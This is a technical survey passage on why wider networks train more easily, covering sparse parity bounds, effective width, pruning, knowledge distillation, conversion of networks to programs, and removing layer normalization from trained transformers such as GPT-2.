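For 100 bits and k = 3, there are 161,700 choices, so the left side has to exceed about 81,000. A designer can reach that with more parameters, longer training or more data, or can accept a low success rate. The theorem assumes that errors in the measured slopes are as unhelpful as possible, but ordinary random errors are less of a problem. It also gives only a minimum, so a network that meets it can still fail.

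To show that wider networks can learn from fewer examples, Edelman and colleagues initialized each hidden neuron with weights of 1 on s randomly chosen bits and 0 on the rest. Training could still change the zero weights. A neuron is lucky if its s bits include all k relevant ones. A lucky neuron has to pick out the relevant bits from s candidates instead of D, which takes on the order of s^(k−1) examples instead of D^(k−1).

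Suppose there are 100 bits and k = 4. If each neuron starts with 50 connections, about one neuron in 17 is lucky. With 10 connections, only about one in 19,000 is, so the network has to be about 1,100 times as wide to contain one, but a lucky neuron then needs only about 1/125 as many examples. Only the lucky neurons have to find the answer. The network includes the surplus ones because nobody knows in advance which neurons will be lucky. In the full theorem, the number of examples has an additional factor of D², which Edelman and colleagues believe a modified training rule would remove.

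They then tested ordinary training in about 200,000 runs, with widths from 10 to 100,000 neurons and from 100 to a million examples. Wider networks succeeded more often, needed fewer examples and took fewer steps, and extra width never hurt. Classical theory would predict that extra width lowers test accuracy, since a larger network can memorize more. More data sometimes hurt narrow networks, but not wide ones. Starting each neuron with just two connections worked best. On 16 real tabular datasets, wider networks were also usually more accurate, and in some cases they beat carefully tuned random forests, a standard method for such data.

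Barak and colleagues' evidence against random search is compatible with this account, in which width provides a parallel search, because in both studies a neuron finds the positions by accumulating small slopes rather than by guessing. The studies limited different resources. Barak and colleagues' networks saw new examples at every step, so a typical neuron could eventually accumulate enough of these slopes. Edelman and colleagues' networks reused a fixed set of examples, which might be too few for a typical neuron but enough for a lucky one.

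### Effective width

A thousand identical neurons have no better chance of being lucky than one, so Singh and colleagues measure how many different functions the hidden neurons compute. The effective width R, at a resolution δ, is the smallest number of basis functions whose weighted sums come within δ of every neuron's function. The distance between two functions is the total output weight that a network would need to produce their difference. A thousand copies of one neuron have an effective width of 1, while a thousand slightly different neurons may have an effective width of 20 at a coarse resolution and several hundred at a fine one.

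Their model of training replaces the data with an oracle. For each neuron and each input, the optimizer queries the average slope and receives the true value plus an error of at most τ in either direction. The errors can be the worst possible within that limit. The optimizer may use the answers in almost any way, except that it must leave the hidden neurons unchanged if every answer is zero. So if every true slope at the start is smaller than τ in magnitude, the oracle can return zero every time, and the hidden neurons never change.

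A simple count then gives the minimum number of neurons. Different parities are completely uncorrelated, so any one slope can exceed τ for at most about 1/τ² of them. A network with P neurons and D inputs has P × D slopes. To have a detectable slope for every possible target, it needs

P × D ÷ τ² ≥ number of possible targets ≈ Dᵏ ÷ k!

Dividing by D shows why the required width grows like D^(k−1) × τ². Most of Singh and colleagues' proof is devoted to showing that neurons with similar functions also have similar slopes, which lets them replace P with the effective width.

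Averaging a slope over N fresh examples leaves an error of about 1/√N, so τ² is about 1/N. The requirement becomes

N × R ≈ D^(k−1)

up to constants and logarithmic factors. For D = 100 and k = 3, the product is about 10,000. With 10,000 examples, a handful of neurons is enough. With 1,000 examples the network needs an effective width of about 10, and with 100 examples about 100. Once it has found the three positions, about three neurons can compute the answer. The constants matter at this scale, since the factor k! alone would reduce 10,000 to about 1,700.

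Singh and colleagues also describe networks that come close to this limit. Each neuron adds up a pool of s inputs. If a pool contains two of the three relevant positions, the neuron's slope for the third is about 1/s. A pool of 10 gives a slope of about 0.1, which takes on the order of 100 examples to detect. The network needs on the order of (100/10)² = 100 such pools, times a logarithmic factor, for every pair of positions to appear together in at least one. A single pool of all 100 inputs needs few neurons, but its slopes are about 0.01, which take on the order of 10,000 examples to detect.

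The frontier of 10,000 depends on two assumptions. The first is that all first-layer weights start at zero or above, whereas ordinary networks start with mixed signs. For mixed signs, Singh and colleagues could prove only a bound weaker by a factor of D, about 100 in this example. The second is that training combines information from successive examples as if the neurons did not change, which is only roughly true early in training.

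The experiments used k = 3 and between 5 and 11 bits. Effective width summed over all training steps grew roughly with D², as predicted. Some networks succeeded without ever having a large effective width, but they trained for longer. Beyond a certain effective width, 10-bit networks with more of it fitted their training data sooner but did not become accurate on new data any sooner.

Singh and colleagues suspect that the output layer causes this. When the effective width approaches the number of examples, the output weights can fit the training answers without any change to the hidden neurons. As the remaining error shrinks, so does the gradient that would move the hidden neurons to the right positions. The same situation makes fitting easy in Livni and colleagues' argument. A network wide enough to guarantee a low training loss can therefore take longer to learn the actual rule. In the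 experiments, networks with stronger weight decay stayed closer to the predicted limit.

### Training wide and pruning afterwards

If extra width helps a network learn but also makes it fit noise, an engineer might train a wide network and then prune it. Girardin and colleagues calculated when this gives the best possible result for a network with one hidden layer whose neurons square their inputs. A D × D matrix fully describes the function that such a network computes from D inputs, and the network's width p limits the matrix to p independent directions. The target has many directions of decreasing strength, with the strength of the i-th proportional to i^(−γ), and the training answers contain random noise.

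At full width, with weak weight decay, the trained table contains the target's strongest directions plus many weak ones that only fit the noise. Pruning here means keeping the strongest directions and deleting the rest, which differs from deleting individual weights. The best number to keep grows like

(N ÷ D)^(1/(2γ))

For D = 400, N = 40,000 and γ = 1.25, this is about six directions out of 400, ignoring constants. With this choice, the error falls with more data at the Bayes-optimal rate, the fastest any method could achieve. In this example, ten times as much data cuts the error to about a quarter.

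The result holds when weight decay is weak and N lies between about D and D^(1+2γ). Outside these conditions, pruning doesn't help because the network isn't overfitting. With well-chosen weight decay, for example, the full-width network reaches the optimal rate without pruning.

A network trained at the right small width from the start also reaches the optimal rate. The surplus neurons therefore don't improve the rate in this model, but they can save training runs. At full width the loss has no spurious minima, so an engineer can train once and choose the final size afterwards, whereas finding the right width or weight decay directly may take several runs.

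Girardin and colleagues derived these rates with methods from statistical physics that are not fully rigorous, and the rates describe the lowest point of the loss rather than the path of gradient descent. In their experiments, networks trained with gradient-based optimization matched the predictions closely, even with a single hidden neuron. Training apparently found the best solutions for narrow networks too, so this model doesn't reproduce the gap seen in the Game of Life between what a network can represent and what it can learn.

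### Where each explanation stops

These theories describe different obstacles, and removing one can leave the others. The four-neuron XOR network is trained on every possible input and its slopes are exact, so more precise measurements would not help. It needs a better starting point or more neurons. Safran and Shamir's networks also have exact slopes, and all their neurons are active. Extra chances of a neuron starting with useful weights don't explain their results well, because going from 20 neurons to 22 adds very few chances. It seems more likely that an extra neuron opens a way down from points that would otherwise be minima. In sparse parity, the obstacle is a long plateau where the slopes are too small to measure reliably, and a few neurons are enough if the measurements are precise.

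The search account works best when a single neuron can succeed alone, as in XOR. In a deep network, a useful group of neurons usually spans several layers and overlaps with other groups, so nobody knows how to count how many random draws the network gets.

Results about the loss landscape show whether poor local minima exist, but not how often training reaches them or how long training takes when there are none. Training can also fail because it gets stuck on a plateau.

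The information account applies to a wide range of training algorithms, but it sets only a lower limit and does not guarantee that gradient descent uses the information it receives well. Sparse parity is also a deliberately extreme case. In most real tasks, a partly correct feature already helps a little, as a partly correct edge detector does in an image classifier, so these tasks may need much less width than the parity bounds suggest.

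The theories also differ in what they imply about removing the surplus later. In sparse parity, the unlucky neurons have no further use once training has found the positions, and in XOR an engineer could merge the near-copies. In the tangent kernel regime, every weight contributes a little to the correction, so no particular group of weights is surplus at the end. If such a network still works without most of its weights, this is more likely because many small contributions average out, as in El Cheairi and colleagues' theorem, than because those weights were needed only for training.

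## Can a small network be taught what it cannot discover by itself?

A small network can often learn from a larger one what it fails to learn from the data alone, provided it has enough parameters to represent the solution. The advantage shrinks or disappears when the small network has enough data to train on. Someone also usually has to train the larger network first.

### Learning from another network's answers

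In distillation, the student can learn from the teacher's outputs either instead of the correct labels or in addition to them. A classifier computes a score z for each class, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities:

probability of class a = exp(zₐ ÷ T) ÷ sum over all classes of exp(z ÷ T)

The temperature T is normally 1, and higher values bring the probabilities closer together. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, proposed raising it for both networks during distillation. The student then minimizes

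loss = (1 − λ) × label loss + λ × T² × teacher loss

The label loss is −log of the probability that the student gives the correct class. The teacher loss is the average of −log of the student's probability over all classes, weighted by the teacher's probabilities. λ sets the balance between the two losses. Raising the temperature T shrinks the slopes of the teacher loss in proportion to 1/T², and the factor T² compensates.

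Suppose there are only three classes, and the teacher is given a handwritten 2 that slightly resembles a 3. The teacher outputs logits of 10 for "2", 4 for "3" and 0 for "7".

| Target for the student | "2" | "3" | "7" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Teacher at T = 1 | 99.75% | 0.25% | 0.005% |
| Teacher at T = 5 | 69.6% | 21.0% | 9.4% |

Suppose one student has the same logits as the teacher and another has the logits for "3" and "7" swapped. Both give "2" the same probability, so they have the same label loss, and training on the label alone can't correct the swap. The teacher loss is higher for the second student, by 0.01 at temperature 1 and by 0.09 at temperature 5. Multiplying by T² = 25 increases the difference at temperature 5 to 2.3.

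### The first students

In 2006, Rich Caruana and two colleagues trained small networks to imitate large collections of models. The small networks often lost no accuracy despite having a thousandth of the parameters. In *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, Ba and Caruana (2013) used the same idea to test whether a network with one hidden layer could represent what a deep network had learned. They used TIMIT, a collection of recorded speech in which the task is to identify the speech sounds. The teacher averaged the logits of nine convolutional networks. The students were trained on the same 1.1 million data points as ordinary networks, but with the teacher's logits in place of the labels.

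| Network | Parameters | Learned from | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, 8,000 neurons | 12 million | Labels | 23.1% |
| One hidden layer, 8,000 neurons | 12 million | Teacher | 21.6% |
| Three hidden layers | 12 million | Labels | 21.9% |
| One hidden layer, 400,000 neurons | 180 million | Labels | 23.6% |
| One hidden layer, 400,000 neurons | 180 million | Teacher | 20.0% |
| Single convolutional network | 13 million | Labels | 19.5% |
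| Nine convolutional networks (teacher) | 125 million | Labels | 18.5% |

The shallow network with 8,000 neurons could represent a function about as accurate as the three-layer network's, but it didn't learn one from the labels. Ba and Caruana concluded that the complexity of a learned function is different from the size of the network best suited to learning it. Overfitting was at least part of the reason, since the shallow networks trained on labels began to overfit before they had learned an accurate function. The teacher may have helped by smoothing over wrong labels and showing which sounds were easy to confuse.

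These students were shallow rather than small, whereas Hinton and colleagues instead reduced the number of neurons. On 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, a network with two layers of 1,200 neurons made 67 errors. A network with two layers of 800 made 146 errors when it learned from labels alone and 74 when it also learned from the larger network. However, only the large network had trained with dropout and randomly shifted images. The small network could clearly represent the better function, but the comparison doesn't show that it needed a teacher to learn it.

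A second experiment shows how much information the teacher's small probabilities carry. Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student misclassified 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, mostly because its constant term for that class was far too low. When they raised this one number, it misclassified only 14. The student must therefore have learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the teacher assigned to "3" for images of other digits.

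### Half-trained teachers

Sparse parity is a harder test because no wrong answer is closer to right than another, so a perfect teacher has no useful small probabilities to pass on. In *Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum*, Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues (2024) used the parity of 6 bits out of 100. They trained a teacher with 50,000 hidden neurons and students with 100 or 1,000, each for 20 million steps with one new example per step.

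In progressive distillation, the student learns from a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the teacher saved during its training. Panigrahi and colleagues used 200 checkpoints, saved 100,000 steps apart. Their students learned the task about as fast as a much larger network, and faster than students that learned only from the final teacher or only from the correct labels.

Almost all of this help came from a short period of the teacher's training. The teacher's accuracy stayed at chance for nearly half of its training, then rose sharply between about 9.7 and 10.8 million steps. Panigrahi and colleagues trained students for a million steps with a single checkpoint from the beginning, middle or end of this rise, and then with the final teacher. Only the students trained with the middle checkpoint reached 100% accuracy.

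The reason is that a perfect teacher's answers are uncorrelated with every single bit, relevant or not. With bits written as 1 or −1, as before, multiplying the correct answer by any one bit gives a product of five or seven bits, which averages zero over random inputs.

A half-trained teacher has found the relevant bits but can't yet combine them correctly. Its output still contains something like a weighted vote:

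output ≈ c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + c₁₀₀x₁₀₀ + terms that combine several bits

Panigrahi and colleagues prove for a simplified training procedure that the weights c of the k relevant bits are at least on the order of 1/k, while those of the other bits are at most on the order of 1/(kD), where D is the total number of bits. With k = 6 and D = 100, that is about 1/6 against 1/600, ignoring constants. A student that imitates this output therefore gets much steeper slopes for the relevant bits. It can tell them from the others with on the order of k² = 36 examples, times a logarithmic factor, whereas a network that learns from labels needs on the order of D^(k−1), or ten billion. As the teacher approaches the exact parity, the vote weakens and the student loses this signal.

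The experiments used a temperature of 0.0001, which turns the teacher's probabilities into nearly definite answers and so removes almost all information about its uncertainty. These answers differ from the correct labels only where the teacher is wrong, so the useful information was in the pattern of its mistakes.

The vote can involve groups of bits instead of single ones. Another teacher, trained at a higher learning rate, showed no clear preference for the relevant bits individually but did for pairs and triples of them. Its middle checkpoint also helped. A task with three levels of parities needed two intermediate checkpoints because the teacher learned different groups of bits at different times.

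The proof doesn't account for the teacher's training, in which the teacher has to find the positions from labels before any student can benefit. It also assumes large batches of examples, whereas the experiments used one example at a time.

### Progressive distillation on language

Panigrahi and colleagues found a similar pattern in transformers that fill in missing tokens. They first used sentences from an artificial grammar. The teacher had 32 attention heads and the student had 8. The teacher's loss barely changed for the first 5% of training and then dropped quickly over the next 20%. In the middle of this drop, its predictions depended most heavily on the immediate neighbors of the missing token. Later it relied more on distant words.

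The checkpoint from that moment was the most useful one to add to the final teacher. Short-range patterns seem to be the easy first step here, as single bits are for parity. Students taught with several checkpoints also became better at using long contexts and representing the grammar's structure. On text from Wikipedia and books, progressive distillation improved the accuracy of a student a third as wide as its teacher.

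On the grammar, though, the advantage shrank as students trained for longer. At temperature 1, a 16-head student sometimes did worse with the checkpoints than with the final teacher alone. These experiments show that intermediate teachers can speed up learning, but not that they let a student learn language patterns it would otherwise never learn.

Later work has applied the idea to large language models. *Following the Teacher's Footsteps* (2026) uses checkpoints saved during a teacher's fine-tuning to train students for specialized domains. *Curriculum Learning-Guided Progressive Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a teacher that suits the student at first may stop doing so as the student improves. Besides checkpoints, engineers can use pruned versions of a large teacher or a series of models of increasing size.

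### Teaching through easier examples

A network may also learn a hard task without a teacher if its training data include the parts of the task. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) uses a parity task with 64 ordinary bits and four control bits. Each control bit selects its own group of four ordinary bits. If only one control bit is on, the answer is the parity of its group. If all four are on, it is the parity of all 16 bits in their groups.

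Forty networks, each with two hidden layers of 128 neurons, were trained only on the composite task with all four control bits on. None learned it within two billion examples. When the data also included the four simple tasks, 27 of 40 networks learned the composite task within that limit, and most of those needed fewer than 200 million examples.

By the rule from the previous section, finding 16 positions among 64 directly takes on the order of 64¹⁵ examples (about 10²⁷), while finding four takes on the order of 64³ (about 260,000). Michaud and colleagues suggest that the first hidden layer learns the four small parities and the second combines the results, so no layer has to find all 16 positions at once. Networks with one hidden layer have no second layer to combine the parities. They learned much more slowly, and 19 of 40 succeeded.

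The successful networks had the same number of neurons as the failures, so extra width does not explain their success. However, someone had to know how to divide the task, and Michaud and colleagues call their example fairly contrived. They also note that developers can train many narrow systems, such as self-driving cars, on narrow data. Still, the result may partly explain why broadly trained models do so well at specialized tasks. Training on broad data may teach them the simpler skills that the specialized ones depend on.

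### Pruning against distillation

If a skill is easiest to learn in a broad network, an engineer who wants a small specialist has to extract the skill from that network. Michaud and colleagues compared pruning with distillation and with training from scratch, first on handwritten even digits. They started from a network with two layers of 1,200 neurons and required every small network to reach 97% accuracy. For a given number of neurons, pruning followed by retraining needed fewer examples to reach this accuracy than distillation or training from scratch.

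They then repeated the comparison on Python code. They pruned Llama-3.2-1B and retrained it on code, distilled the larger Llama-3.1-8B into new networks of various sizes, and trained other networks from scratch. Pruning again needed far less data for a given network size and loss.

This result is useful to anyone who already has a suitable model, but it doesn't measure all the training involved. The pruned model kept weights from pretraining on a vast amount of text, while the students started from random weights, and the comparison doesn't count that pretraining. Michaud and colleagues also didn't tune the training settings for each size, and they call the result tentative.

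Pruning was worse at separating skills. In one parity experiment, Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two composite tasks and tried to keep the first while removing the second. They deleted the neurons whose removal least affected the first task. Accuracy on that task fell quickly, but 1,000 steps of further training often restored it. Those steps were too few to learn the task from scratch, so pruning must have left part of the mechanism intact. It often left part of the second task's mechanism too, because the two tasks shared neurons. The amount of overlap varied between random initializations.

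Additional training before pruning helped. Michaud and colleagues trained the network further on the first task with a penalty proportional to

sum over neurons of √(sum of the neuron's squared weights)

Two neurons with one weight of 1 each add 2 to this sum, while a single neuron with two weights of 1 adds only 1.41. The penalty therefore moves the computation into fewer neurons. After applying it, Michaud and colleagues could delete more of the network, and they couldn't recover the second task at any level of pruning.

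With the penalty, loss rose less steeply as the language model was pruned, but pruning and retraining without the penalty was more efficient overall. After moderate retraining, deleting random components worked about as well as deleting those with the least estimated effect on Python. Either the model has no separate group of Python neurons, or this simple scoring method can't find it.

### When a teacher is worth its cost

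A fair comparison has to count the teacher's computation. Training a network takes roughly three times as much computation per token as running it, so running a teacher three times the student's size takes about as much computation as training the student.

For example, suppose a student with one billion parameters trains on 20 billion tokens, and its teacher has seven billion parameters and trained on 140 billion tokens. Producing the teacher's answers takes about 2.3 times as much computation as training the student, and training the teacher takes about 49 times as much. An engineer could instead use that computation to train the student on far more text.

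Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured this trade-off with language models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. They fitted a formula of the form

student loss = teacher loss + g × (A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β)^γ

Here N is the student's number of parameters and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The factor g depends on the teacher's loss and on how that loss compares with the one the student would reach without a teacher. The remaining letters are constants fitted to the data. The formula predicted the results to within about 1%. The teacher's size and training data affected the results only by changing the teacher's loss.

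The best choice depends on whether a teacher already exists:

| Situation | Better choice for the lowest loss |
|---|---|
| No teacher exists, and only one student is wanted | Ordinary training |
| A teacher exists or will serve other purposes, and the student's budget is modest | Distillation |
| The student has a very large budget of data or computation | Ordinary training matches or beats distillation |

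Larger students need a larger budget before ordinary training catches up with distillation. A better teacher can also produce a worse student. Busbridge and colleagues observed this "capacity gap" when the teacher's predictions became too hard for the student to match. They attribute it to a difference in how well the two networks can learn, which depends on training as well as size.

Newer studies also find that the strongest teacher isn't always the best. *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes work by Lu and Liu in which small or undertrained teachers improved larger students during pretraining, while stronger teachers produced the same gain or a smaller one.

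When text is scarce, a teacher can be worthwhile even if it requires a lot of computation. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) treats distillation as a way to use more computation in place of more data, since it extracts more information from the same text. A student can benefit even from a teacher no larger than itself. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), self-distillation, in which a model learns from data that an earlier copy generated, could beat ordinary pretraining with the best regularization.

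### From a network to a program

The student can also be a program. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes MIPS, a method that turns small trained networks into Python programs. The networks are recurrent, meaning they read a list one item at a time and update a set of numbers, called the hidden state, after each item.

MIPS first looks for the smallest network that can learn the task. It tries five random initializations for each size until one network reaches 100% test accuracy, then searches for smaller sizes that also work. For the task of recalling the item from k steps earlier, the smallest successful network had a hidden state of k + 1 numbers. That is just enough to store the current item and the k before it, so training on this task needed no surplus numbers in the hidden state.

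The weights of such a network usually look random, because many sets of weights compute the same function. If one layer mixes the numbers in the hidden state and the next undoes the mixing, the output stays the same. MIPS looks for a version with simple weights and rounds those within 0.01 of a whole number. This step changed its program for adding the last five numbers from one full of constants such as 198 and 483 to one that stored the five numbers and added them.

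MIPS then groups the hidden states that occur in practice. If they form a few tight clusters or a regular grid, it replaces them with bits or whole numbers and searches for short formulas that reproduce the network's updates. In the network for adding binary numbers, it found four clusters, representing the current digit of the answer and the carry. With b for the old carry and c and d for the two input digits, the program computes

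new digit = 1 if b + c + d is odd, otherwise 0

new carry = 1 if b + c + d is more than 1, otherwise 0

This is the method people use on paper. Michaud and colleagues also used the verification tool Dafny to prove that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly, which no set of test sums could establish.

MIPS found a correct program for 32 of the 62 tasks that a recurrent network had already learned perfectly. It worked for running sums, several parities and some simple laws of motion, but failed on addition in bases 3 to 7. In some networks, noise or curvature put a few hidden states in the wrong place on the grid, so the search for an exact formula failed. Other networks, such as those that output the most frequent digit so far, used continuous quantities that didn't form a grid. Michaud and colleagues leave transformers and much larger networks to future work.

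### The part of the gap that teaching closes

A teacher can't increase a student network's capacity. In Ba and Caruana's speech experiments, networks with about a million parameters were about equally accurate whether they learned from labels or from the teacher. Only larger students, which could represent a better function than the one they learned from labels, benefited from the teacher.

Even when a small network can represent a solution, training it on a teacher's outputs may not be enough to find it. In the experiment with even digits, distillation couldn't consistently reach 97% accuracy with fewer than 25 hidden neurons. Aggressive pruning and retraining could, so networks of that size can represent a solution. Unlike the students, the pruned networks had the advantage of starting from weights already trained on the task.

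Even the smaller parity students had 100 neurons, although six can be enough to represent the parity of six bits. Progressive distillation let them learn with far fewer neurons than the teacher's 50,000, but Panigrahi and colleagues didn't test whether it works at the minimum size. A more direct test would be to distill a wide Game of Life network into the 25-weight network that rarely learns the rule from examples.

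Busbridge and colleagues found that, with unlimited data, ordinary training and distillation bring a student language model of a given size to the same loss. This suggests that the teacher mainly reduces the amount of data the student needs, although both methods could still miss better weights that the student could represent. Sparse parity is therefore the clearest case in which teaching closes the size gap. The student can compute the answer but would take too long to find the relevant inputs. A larger network can find those inputs first, or, as in the composite task, a person who knows the parts of the task can put them in the training data.

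## Which parts of an architecture can be taken out once training is over?

Engineers can discard a teacher network after training because it is separate from its student. Other training aids are inside the network they help to train. Engineers can merge some of these into neighboring weights without changing the network's function, and delete others because only the training loss depended on them. Layer normalization and positional encodings are harder to remove because the finished network uses both, but after a fairly short period of further training, it can do nearly as well without them.

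### Layers that multiply into one

A linear layer multiplies its input x by a table of weights, W. If a second linear layer follows directly, with no ReLU or other nonlinear function in between, the pair computes

W₂(W₁x) = (W₂W₁)x

After training, an engineer can multiply the weight tables of two consecutive linear layers and keep only the product. If each layer takes in and puts out 1,000 numbers, this replaces two million weights with one million. The second layer adds nothing to what the network can represent, but it changes how the network learns.

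A single weight shows why. As in Sign-In, replace w with a product a × b, and let s be the slope of the loss for w. The slope for a is then b × s and the slope for b is a × s. After one small step of gradient descent, the product has changed by about

−η × (a² + b²) × s

where η is the learning rate. An ordinary weight would have changed by −η × s. If a and b are both 2, the product moves eight times as far as an ordinary weight, and if both are 0.1, it moves only a fiftieth as far. A weight that has begun to grow therefore speeds up. With whole tables of weights, the steps get larger in directions where the product has already grown. Sanjeev Arora, Nadav Cohen and Elad Hazan analyzed this effect in 2018 and found that extra linear layers could speed up training even on some linear regression problems, which need only one layer.

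Most networks have nonlinear functions between their layers, so the layers can't be merged exactly. *From Deep to Shallow* (2026) starts from networks in which another method has already replaced some of these functions with the identity function. The layers on either side could then be merged exactly, but in a convolutional network two successive 3×3 filters cover a 5×5 area, so the merged filter would need 25 weights instead of 9. The paper keeps the merged filter at 3×3 and finds its weights by fine-tuning, so the merged layer only approximates the original two.

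### Folding in normalization and parallel branches

Batch normalization, common in image classifiers, keeps a neuron's sum z within a steady range during training. It computes

γ × (z − μ) ÷ σ + β

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of z, and γ and β are trainable. During training, μ and σ come from the current batch of examples. Afterwards the network uses fixed averages, so the whole formula is linear in z. If the neuron computes z = wx + b, an engineer can drop the normalization and use

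new w = γw ÷ σ

new b = γ(b − μ) ÷ σ + β

With w = 0.6, b = 0.1, μ = 0.5, σ = 2, γ = 3 and β = 0.2, the new weight is 0.9 and the new constant is −0.4. For an input of 1, both versions output 0.5.

Parallel linear branches can be merged into one after training by adding their weights. If a layer adds the outputs of two linear branches to its own input, it computes W₁x + W₂x + x, which equals (W₁ + W₂ + I)x, where I is the identity matrix. Two branches with the same structure receive the same gradient, so under gradient descent their sum moves twice as far at each step, just as a single branch would with double the learning rate. To change training more than that, the branches have to differ, for instance in their shape or normalization.

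*Train Overcomplete, Deploy Compact* (2026) adds temporarily nonlinear branches to a small module that helps a pruned language model recover. Their activation function starts linear, becomes nonlinear during training and returns to linear by the end, so the branches still merge exactly. Starting linear also avoids disturbing the pretrained model.

Merging during training is riskier than merging afterward. A low-rank adapter is a pair of narrow linear layers that engineers add alongside a large table of existing weights. They can merge the adapter into the table, start a new one and repeat, so that many small updates build up into a larger one. *Reversible Foundations* (2026), which describes a language model that its developers enlarged in stages, reports that this worked below a billion parameters. At 120 billion parameters training diverged, and the developers stopped merging.

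### Parts that serve only the training loss

Some components can be removed because the final output does not depend on them. In one kind of self-supervised learning, an image network trains without labels by comparing two altered versions of the same photograph, for example one cropped and one recolored. The loss falls when the network's outputs for the two versions are similar and its outputs for different photographs differ. Engineers usually put a small network, called a projection head, between the main network and this loss, and discard it after training.

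All the gradients reach the main network through the head, so the head affects what the main network learns. Without the head, the loss would push the main network to discard everything that differs between the two versions of an image, including color and orientation, which a later task might need. The head can discard this information instead, while the main network keeps it. Ting Chen and colleagues, who popularized the technique with their SimCLR method in 2020, found that the values going into the head were more useful for classification than the values coming out.

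Language models can have a similar attachment that predicts an additional token. The model in *Reversible Foundations* trains on

loss = loss for the next token + 0.3 × loss for the token after it

A separate block makes the second prediction, using the main network's internal state and the correct next token. Gradients from this second loss flow back into the main network and train its state to include information about a token further ahead. The block has 291 million of the smallest model's 1.78 billion parameters, or 16%. The main prediction doesn't depend on the block, so it stays the same when the block is deleted. The developers kept the block while the model grew to 9 billion parameters and removed it for the 120-billion version, which they continued to train. Developers can also keep such a block after training and use its predictions to generate text faster.

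### Removing layer normalization

Layer normalization is a harder case because the finished model's main computation passes through it. Inside a transformer, a list of numbers represents each token, and every layer adds something to that list. Before each layer reads the list x, layer normalization computes

γ × (x − μ) ÷ σ + β

Layer normalization resembles batch normalization, but μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the list of numbers representing a single token. The lists (2, 4) and (20, 40) both become (−1, 1) before γ scales them and β shifts them. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) describes folding γ and β into the next layer's weights. Subtracting the mean is also linear. Dividing by σ is not linear, because σ differs from token to token, so no fixed set of weights can replace it exactly.

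Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues removed LayerNorm from all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025). They replaced σ with a constant, its average over many tokens. If that average is 5, the two lists above become (−0.2, 0.2) and (−2, 2), so the layers that follow have to work with inputs that differ in scale.

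Making this change everywhere at once damaged the models beyond repair. Baroni and colleagues therefore removed one normalization at a time and fine-tuned the model for a few steps after each. They started with the normalizations before the feedforward layers, then removed those before the attention layers, and finally the one before the output. The smallest model took 300 steps of about half a million tokens each, and the largest took 800. They also added a penalty for differences in σ between tokens. An early version without this penalty worked only for the smallest model.

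Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, found that the layers don't have to go one by one. Leaving out the mean and the learned scales, they replaced each normalization with

g × (x ÷ σ) + (1 − g) × c × x

where c is a constant chosen to match the normalized values. They lowered g gradually from 1 to 0 in all the layers together. The table shows the loss on web text after fine-tuning.

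| GPT-2 size | Normalization kept | Removed one at a time | All faded out except the last | All faded out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 3.058 | 3.069 |
| Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.755 | 2.772 |
| Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.628 | 2.623 |
| XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.514 | 2.531 |

Removing the XL model's layer normalization layers one at a time increased its loss by 0.025, which raises perplexity by about 2.6%. Baroni and colleagues expected further fine-tuning to close the gap, but it stayed about the same. They concluded that layer normalization gives a small benefit that extra training can't replace.

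The last normalization also keeps training from lowering the loss by scaling up the final list of numbers, because it gives the same output when every number is doubled. Without it, the model can become more confident just by making those numbers larger. If there are only two possible tokens, with logits of 2 and 0, the first gets a probability of 88%. Doubling the logits raises this to 98%, which lowers the loss whenever the first token is correct. Kanavalau and colleagues saw the logits grow rapidly in small models trained without the last normalization, and stopped the growth with a penalty that holds the final list near a fixed size.

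They also tested whether normalization can be removed while a model is still learning its task. As they trained models of 1 to 30 million parameters on simple stories, they gradually removed the internal normalizations, which raised the loss by 0.7–1.5%. Folding the remaining constants into neighboring weights made the largest of these models up to 18% faster at generating text.

In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) removed all 25 layer normalizations from a modified version of the smallest GPT-2, and the loss rose by only 0.009. Another model, trained from scratch with a substitute that is easier to analyze mathematically, ended with a loss about 0.11 higher than that of the model without normalization. This fits the idea that normalization matters more during learning than afterwards, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because the substitute is itself a kind of normalization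 and the model without normalization had 5,000 extra training steps. Researchers have also trained toy language models with no normalization, so learning doesn't always require it, though Baroni and colleagues doubt that this would work for large models.

### Three texts that broke the largest model

The averages in the table hide a rare failure. On The Pile, a more varied collection of text, the XL model that Baroni and colleagues had stripped of normalization had an average loss of 130, compared with about 2.5 for the versions that kept it. Yet its median loss was 1.09, close to the original model's 1.01. Three of the 10,000 texts accounted for nearly all of the difference in average loss. Each contained a character or combination of characters, such as a tab right after a line break, that didn't occur in the fine-tuning text. At such points the loss reached up to 5 million, and it stayed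 extremely high for many of the following tokens.

Normalization had apparently protected the model from unfamiliar input, since dividing by σ shrinks an unusually large list. But removing it doesn't always cause this failure. The XL models of Kanavalau and colleagues, for example, had losses of 2.53 and 2.65 on The Pile. Kanavalau and colleagues still treat robustness to unusual inputs as an open question, because they didn't test their method on large modern models.

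### Easier attribution, up to a point

One reason to remove layer normalization is to make a model easier to analyze. In direct logit attribution, a researcher estimates how much one component, such as an attention head, contributes directly to the score of a particular token. The component's output is one term in a sum, so this estimate would be simple if the final step were linear. But layer normalization divides by the sum's standard deviation, σ, so removing one term changes σ and rescales every other term. Researchers using this method leave out that effect by treating σ as fixed.

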